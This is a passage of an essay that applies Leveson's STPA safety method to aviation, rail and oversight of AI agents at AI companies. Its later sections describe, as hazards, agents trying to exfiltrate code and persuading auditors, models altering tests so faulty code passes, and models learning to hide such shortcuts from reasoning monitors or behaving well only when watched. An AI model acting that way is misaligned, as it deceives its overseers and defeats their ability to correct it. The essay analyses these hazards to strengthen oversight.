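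The analysis found gaps in these safeguards. The limiter checked each command separately, so it would let through commands that were acceptable individually but dangerous together. It also kept no record of earlier commands, so the network could swing the aircraft back and forth more and more violently without exceeding a limit. The team could not easily change the limits that triggered the automatic shut-off, so the only way to test it was to fly the aircraft up to the real limits.

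The remote pilot's display showed whether "autonomy mode" was on, but the mode could be on without the network being in control, a problem airline pilots would recognise. This is the ambiguous interface from Leveson's 1997 list. According to the abstract of the 2023 paper on the project, which MIT AeroAstro published, confusion over who was flying could have been catastrophic. The scripted manoeuvre meant to hand control back to the human safely also introduced new risks.

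Bowers and Thomas recommended clearly indicating what the network was doing. But the design was already fixed, so the team had to address some problems through test procedures, which Bowers and Thomas call "band-aids". They advise engineers to apply STPA during design.

Neural networks are hard to explain, even for the people who train them. This approach is attractive for systems that use them because an analyst can check the limits, the displays and the handover without understanding the network. But the analysis does not estimate how likely the network is to do something dangerous, and a safeguard that accounts for every possible behaviour may be too restrictive to be useful.

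In a thesis that MIT summarises, Suzuki (2025) applied the method early, to a plan for semi-automatic trains on Japan's Tokaido Shinkansen. Drivers on this high-speed line will work alongside the automation. In one scenario, a passenger is caught between the train and the platform doors at departure and nobody detects it. In another, the driver gets a spoken instruction that conflicts with the signals and loses time working out which to follow. Both can happen even when every component is working. Suzuki proposed extra monitoring, changes to how drivers receive instructions, and stronger software logic.

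People and machines working as a team have to coordinate who does what, whereas the pilot, the network and the train driver all have fairly definite places in a chain of command. In *Engineering safe human-autonomy teaming using STPA-coordination*, Pennington, Johnson and colleagues (2025) analyze such teams with an extension of STPA that grew out of Johnson's 2017 dissertation at MIT. Stensrud, Valaker and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications*, used the same extension on missions in which people worked with several drones. They observed poor communication, unclear roles, and operators and drones working toward different goals. Because they saw these problems during the missions, the study is better evidence that the problems are real than that STPA would have predicted them.

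### STPA against other methods

All these studies show that STPA finds plausible problems. It is harder to tell whether it finds more of the important ones than other methods do. The best evidence on that is still the blind comparison with HAZOP, a method in which a team goes through a plant's design and asks what would happen if conditions such as flow deviated from what the designers intended.

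*A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) describes the comparison in detail. The system removed carbon dioxide at a fertiliser plant. Before the plant opened, an experienced HAZOP team had produced 436 actions for improving it, but none covered a valve that needed to close when the methanator, another part of the plant, shut down. The omission later contributed to a hydrogen fire. The STPA team did its analysis later but used only information from before the plant opened, and its recommendations would have prevented the fire. It was less than half the size of the HAZOP team, spent less than half the time and knew the plant less well.

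This result is impressive, but the test favoured STPA. The researchers chose a system in which HAZOP had already missed a serious flaw, so STPA could not do worse than HAZOP on that flaw. A fairer test would also include plants where STPA was used first and an accident still happened. The test also covered only one system, and Thomas co-wrote the study. Leveson writes that very few scientific comparisons exist and calls for more. She says many published comparisons have the opposite bias, because they compare HAZOP experts with people new to STPA.

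The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sponsored a broader evaluation. About 20 of its specialists, along with experts from NASA and from European, Brazilian and international aviation bodies, learned STPA and applied it to real systems that had already been through the standard safety process. Thomas and Van Houdt (2024), in *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety*, report that the participants found real flaws that independent teams using existing methods had missed. In a survey afterwards, all the participants said STPA added something to current practice. The survey also covered the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed, in 2018 and 2019, after software repeatedly pushed the nose down. Most participants thought STPA would have caught the aircraft's problems more reliably than current methods.

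The flaws they found are better evidence for the method than the survey, since people who have just spent a project learning a method may well think highly of it. Everyone in the 737 MAX discussion also already knew what had gone wrong. Thomas also co-wrote this report, and Van Houdt was one of the project's sponsors at the FAA. They acknowledge that the exercises were limited in scope, none covered a full certification project, and the answers don't represent the agencies' official positions.

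They also acknowledge that an STPA team usually needs an experienced facilitator, and that becoming one typically takes years of work on large projects. In *An Assessment of STPA as Applied to the Scaled Flight Demonstrator* (2024), flight testers who tried the method on an experimental aircraft credit it with identifying risks they might otherwise have missed. But they also found it slow to learn and apply, and had trouble using it to identify specific hardware or software failures. A team worried about a particular pump or circuit board will still want one of the older methods as well, and Bowers and Thomas agree that STPA doesn't have to be the only method used.

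## What this work implies for human oversight of AI

The Air Force's flight tests of a neural network relied partly on a remote pilot, who had to know what was flying the aircraft and be able to switch it off in time. People who supervise AI systems that write software or do research need the same knowledge and ability. Several researchers have used Leveson's methods to ask whether those supervisors have both, though Leveson herself has said much less about AI.

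### Leveson on autonomy and AI

In 2020 Leveson complained that descriptions of computer-controlled systems often leave out the human controllers. In a more realistic description, a person gives commands to the computer, and even an "unmanned" aircraft usually has a human controller on the ground. She also argued that nobody can judge software safe or unsafe apart from the system it controls. The Ariane 4 rocket's guidance software was safe in that rocket, but reusing it in the Ariane 5 led to an explosion. She put little trust in simulation because it covers only the situations its designers thought of. Self-driving cars had been through billions of simulated cases and still had accidents on real roads.

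In 2023, Leveson and Thomas returned to the role of human operators, who once read gauges and pushed buttons but now monitor computers. They see no way to calculate how likely a person is to make a mistake while monitoring. They accept full autonomy as a reasonable goal for many relatively simple systems, but predict disaster if engineers remove human ingenuity and adaptability from complex ones. Waymo's record is hard to reconcile with this prediction unless driving a taxi around a city counts as relatively simple. Leveson and Thomas also asked how to assure that a component built with AI meets its safety requirements, but left the question open.

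In her 2024 talk at Illinois, Leveson named software and autonomy as sources of new kinds of loss. In one of her examples, a Navy pilot on a planned test aimed at the aircraft in front and tried to fire a dummy missile. The software's designers had programmed it to substitute another missile if the chosen one was badly placed. An antenna stood between the dummy and the target, so the software fired a live missile instead, which nobody involved knew it could do. She listed extending STPA to machine learning as new research, which suggests she didn't consider the existing method sufficient for it.

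Her recent work in hospitals is closer to the everyday supervision of automated advice. *System Safety for Health Information Technology Report* (Thomas, Kim and colleagues, 2025), which Leveson co-wrote, applies STPA to software that gives clinicians alerts and reminders at the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Three or four people manage thousands of rules. No group actively monitors the data on whether the rules still work, and the technical team learns that one is broken mainly when a user chooses to report it. The reason for each rule is in the approval records, but nothing links it to the rule afterwards. So feedback can fail even when the automation consists of rules that a person could read.

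In *Safety-III*, Leveson (2026) adds that designers must leave people room to handle unexpected events. She also warns that a long run without accidents makes people feel safer without making the system safer. MIT's list of her group's publications from 2016 to January 2026 includes no title by Leveson on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models), so the applications that follow are other people's.

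### An AI company as a control structure

In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe (2022) made an early case for applying Leveson's ideas to AI. Dobbe argued that technical choices about a model or algorithm can't make an AI system safe on their own. An analyst also has to consider where people use the system, whom it affects and which institutions surround it.

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies STPA to a scenario in which an AI company uses an agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools, for its own research. The company doesn't know whether it can trust the agent and wants to prevent it from sending secret code outside the company. Other models monitor the agent's work, human auditors inspect suspicious cases, and a team of developers can shut the whole system down.

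Mylius listed the unsafe control actions and worked out causes for four of them. In one loss scenario, the developers detect an attempt to send code out but delay the shutdown, because the company wants the research finished and the security staff lack the authority to insist. In another, the software triggers a reset of the agent's memory, but a bug leaves some of it intact and nothing checks whether the reset worked. An auditor might also approve bad work because the agent has persuaded them it is fine.

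Other researchers had already sketched a safety case (a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe) for this scenario. Mylius found causes that their sketch had not made explicit. That is an easy test to pass, since they never meant the sketch to be exhaustive. Mylius also grants that other systematic methods might have found the same causes.

Mylius suggests using STPA to strengthen such safety cases, which is somewhat at odds with Leveson's views. In 2018 she wrote a paper titled *The Danger of a 'Safety Case'*, and she has long objected to designing a system first and arguing for its safety afterwards. She would presumably prefer that an AI company use the loss scenarios to change its system's design. Mylius does recommend starting the analysis early for that reason.

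*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) analyses a whole company. The company is a generic AI developer, modelled from published safety policies, company reports and the law, with coding agents that can change its own software. The paper defines loss of control as people no longer being able to reliably limit, audit, reverse or halt the changes an AI makes in time to prevent serious harm.

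They first looked for controllers that ought to exist and found four jobs with no named holder in the public documents:

- maintaining the policy on what the model may access
- assessing catastrophic risk from the company's own use of the model
- pausing or restricting a model when confidence in it drops
- reporting safety incidents to the regulator

Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that companies may well have assigned these jobs internally. But outsiders can't check, and two of the four jobs correspond to duties under California law. Leveson would regard the gap as serious. In *A Safety Management System for Health Information Technology (HIT)*, Leveson, Thomas and colleagues (2025) name poorly defined responsibility as a common factor in accidents across industries. They recommend that one person have overall responsibility for safety and report directly to the head of the organisation.

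Carlucci and colleagues also report that the documents name someone who can expand a model's deployment but nobody who can reduce it. This seems slightly overstated, because their table includes a controller who can "authorise or restrict" the scope of deployment. The clearer gap is that the documents give nobody the job of pulling back a model already in use when people begin to doubt it.

### Commands that arrive too late

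One of STPA's four types of unsafe control action is a good command given at the wrong time, which is a particular problem when the controlled system is faster than its controller. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) studied the simplest case, a person controlling a system that contains an AI. They examined how the AI's characteristics could make each part of the control loop fail, and produced a catalogue of causes of loss of control for other analysts to use as prompts in their own analyses. They tried the catalogue on an imaginary intelligence agency whose AI agents search chat messages for bomb threats, and found that many of the entries applied.

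If the AI acts faster than a person can respond, they point out, the person has to act on a prediction of what it will do next, and predictions about a complex AI may be poor. A person may also see that the system should stop and still not stop it, because a business or public service has come to depend on it.

Carlucci and colleagues found a similar problem in their generic company, where the safety team orders an agent's termination only after the agent has done the damage. The approval procedure may have taken too long, or the warning may have sat in a queue.

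Suppose a company can stop an agent's output within 30 seconds of an order to halt. That's quick for a person, though an agent can issue a good many commands in 30 seconds. The bigger issue is when the clock starts. The full delay runs from the harmful action to the end of the output:

total delay = time to detect + time to decide + time to carry out the halt

The 30 seconds covers only the last term, the time to halt the agent. In the generic company that Carlucci and colleagues describe, a person reviews a flagged case about 30 minutes after the agent's session ends, and some sessions last a day. If the agent did something harmful in the first hour of such a session, most of a day could pass before anyone looked at it, so cutting the halt from 30 seconds to 5 would make no practical difference.

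A real company may detect problems much faster. The generic company also has some controls that work immediately, such as blocking risky actions or requiring approval for unusual commands. These suit a fast system better because they act without waiting for a person to notice anything, much as the computer on the Air Force's aircraft switched the network off when it crossed a limit. Halting the agent doesn't undo what it has already done, so the company also needs a way to reverse changes.

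### Safeguards that no longer match the model

A supervisor can also misjudge what an AI can do. Barrett and colleagues describe people who underestimate a model and use safeguards designed for a weaker one, as well as people who overestimate a model and rely on it for work it can't do.

Carlucci and colleagues treat the mismatch as a hazard in itself and derive from it the constraint that safeguards must always match or exceed the model's actual capabilities and autonomy. If the safeguards fall short, the company must notice and either strengthen them or restrict the model to what they can handle. The constraint is hard to meet because it concerns the model's actual capabilities, and the company knows only what its tests have shown. If the tests miss a capability, the company can wrongly believe that its safeguards are sufficient.

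They describe two ways a company can end up there without anyone breaking a rule. In one, which takes a day, the company installs a new model while the monitors are still tuned to the old one. The screen may look the same to the engineer as it did the day before, so the problem closely resembles mode confusion in the cockpit.

Safeguards can also weaken over months. Engineers grant exceptions to the access rules, somebody removes an alarm that has never caught anything, and the amount of AI-written code grows while the number of human reviewers stays the same. Each decision makes sense by itself, but the same pressures drive them all and the safeguards weaken together, so a problem that gets past one is more likely to get past the rest. The defences at Bhopal eroded in a similar way before the leak.

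Carlucci and colleagues propose that companies detect this drift by tracking measures such as the delay between an alert and a response, the number and age of exceptions, and the volume of AI-written code per reviewer. The companies would publish only summaries and give the details to an auditor in confidence, since these could help an attacker.

### Supervising an AI through its written reasoning

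Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and a supervisor can read this reasoning to check what the models are doing. Leveson has not analysed this kind of monitoring, but her control loop describes it well.

Suppose a company asks an AI to repair a faulty program. A supervising engineer can accept the repair, reject it or stop the AI. The engineer is the controller, and the AI working on the program is the controlled process. The AI's written reasoning is feedback, which the engineer uses to build a process model of what the AI has done and why.

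The loss to prevent is harm to customers from a program that doesn't work. One unsafe control action is accepting the repair when the model has only altered the tests so that the broken program passes. An analyst would then ask why a competent engineer might do that. The model's reasoning might mention the altered tests somewhere in fifty pages that the engineer skimmed. It might mention them with a convincing excuse. Or it might not mention them, in which case reading it carefully won't help.

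Training could produce that last case. Suppose the company penalises the model for shortcuts such as altering the tests, and detects them by looking for mentions in the model's written reasoning. The model can then avoid the penalty either by taking fewer shortcuts or by no longer mentioning them. For example, it might take 40 shortcuts in every 100 tasks both before and after the training, but mention 30 of them before and only 10 after.

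The penalty would have made the feedback worse, and with it the supervisor's process model. Anyone judging by the reasoning alone would see shortcuts fall from 30 to 10 and think the penalty was working very well. The stall warning on Air France 447 had a similar defect, because it could go silent when things got worse.

A diagram of the control structure makes the mistake easy to see. The model's reasoning goes up to the supervisor as feedback, and the penalty comes down onto that same reasoning as a command. The resulting requirement is that training must not reward or punish what the model writes in its reasoning. A careful engineer might arrive at that rule without STPA, but the diagram shows the conflict before training starts.

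A second requirement is feedback that doesn't depend on the model's own account of what it did. Without such feedback, nobody could count the shortcuts that the model doesn't mention in its reasoning. In the example, software could list every file the model changed and alert the engineer whenever the list includes a test.

An AI agent's explanation of its code can weaken a review even when the explanation is honest. Carlucci and colleagues point out that a reviewer usually gets the code and the explanation together, and tends to check whether the code does what the explanation describes instead of judging the code on its own. They think this would affect careful reviewers as well as hurried ones, though they have no data on the size of the effect. A company could test it cheaply by having some reviewers read the code before the explanation and comparing how many planted errors each group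 finds.

### Where the comparison with aircraft breaks down

In the cockpit studies, analysts compared what the pilot expected with a written specification of what the automation would do. A trained model has no such specification. Its behaviour comes from billions of numbers set during training, and no table lists its modes or the conditions for switching between them. Rushby could check all seven reachable states of his small autopilot, but analysts cannot do anything comparable with a trained model.

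Engineers in other fields have run into the same problem. In the presentation *Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2026), Negri, a safety head at Amazon Robotics, notes that classical safety standards assume designers have fully specified a machine's behaviour in advance. Negri proposes a separate safety supervisor, derived from STPA, that acts while the robot is running. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025), which draws on experience with systems such as aircraft flight control, expresses concern that methods for assuring AI lack the theories needed to justify confidence in its behaviour.

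The usual reply is that STPA doesn't require knowledge of the model's internals. Mylius argues that hazards can come from events and interactions in the system around a model, which an analyst can study without knowing how the model works. The Air Force example supports this, because Bowers and Thomas found real gaps in the limiter, the display and the handover even though they treated the network as able to do anything.

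This reply is right about a large part of the problem, because an analyst can establish who may order a halt, how long it takes, what the supervisor sees and whether anything confirms that a command worked, all without examining the model's internals. Most of the findings of Mylius and of Carlucci and colleagues concern such matters, and a company could act on them now.

STPA doesn't help much when a system's safety depends on what the model will actually do. It can show that a supervisor relies on the model's written reasoning, but finding out whether that reasoning is accurate takes experiments. Assuming that the model could do anything is also less practical outside an aircraft. The Air Force's computer could keep each of the network's commands within a permitted range, but no simple range separates safe computer code from dangerous code. A safeguard strict enough to stop everything harmful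 would probably stop most of the useful work too.

An autopilot also differs from a trained model in that it follows the same rules whether or not the pilot is watching, so improvements to its display last. Supervising a trained model could change what there is to observe. The penalty on written reasoning is one way this could happen, even if the model doesn't know that anyone is watching. Barrett and colleagues include a stronger possibility in their catalogue, a model that behaves well during tests and pursues other goals when it is less likely to be caught. They present this as a scenario, without evidence of how often it happens.

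STPA can partly accommodate deception. Leveson's definition of an accident includes intentional losses, and her group has used the method for security. Barrett and colleagues add that organisations already control people who may deceive them, though they accept that an AI's speed and the scale of its deception may be different in kind. An analyst can therefore write "the AI manipulates the feedback" as a loss scenario and require a second source of information. But if the company then trains the model against that second source, the model may learn to manipulate it too. A cockpit display can stay fixed for years, but an analyst studying an AI has to repeat the analysis whenever the model or its training changes.

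Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge a related limit in FRAM, the method behind their findings on gradual drift. It assumes that people and machines are doing their best in imperfect conditions, so it doesn't cover an agent that deliberately works around its safeguards. Barrett and colleagues' framework excludes the alignment of AI goals, systems of several AI agents, and systems in which an AI does the supervising. The last exclusion matters because, in the generic company that Carlucci and colleagues describe, AI monitors read the agents' work first and people see only a small selection. Barrett and colleagues also leave open whether the framework would work for an AI far more capable than people. They suggest that if no control structure could contain such a system, the analysis would at least give its designers a reason not to build it.

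Nobody has yet shown that these analyses prevent accidents with AI. Carlucci and colleagues worked from public documents, used language models to propose many of their candidate scenarios, and say they haven't confirmed that any of the hazards occur in practice. They also expect other analysts would draw the system differently and get a different list. An AI company could settle much of this by repeating the fertiliser plant test on one of its own past incidents.
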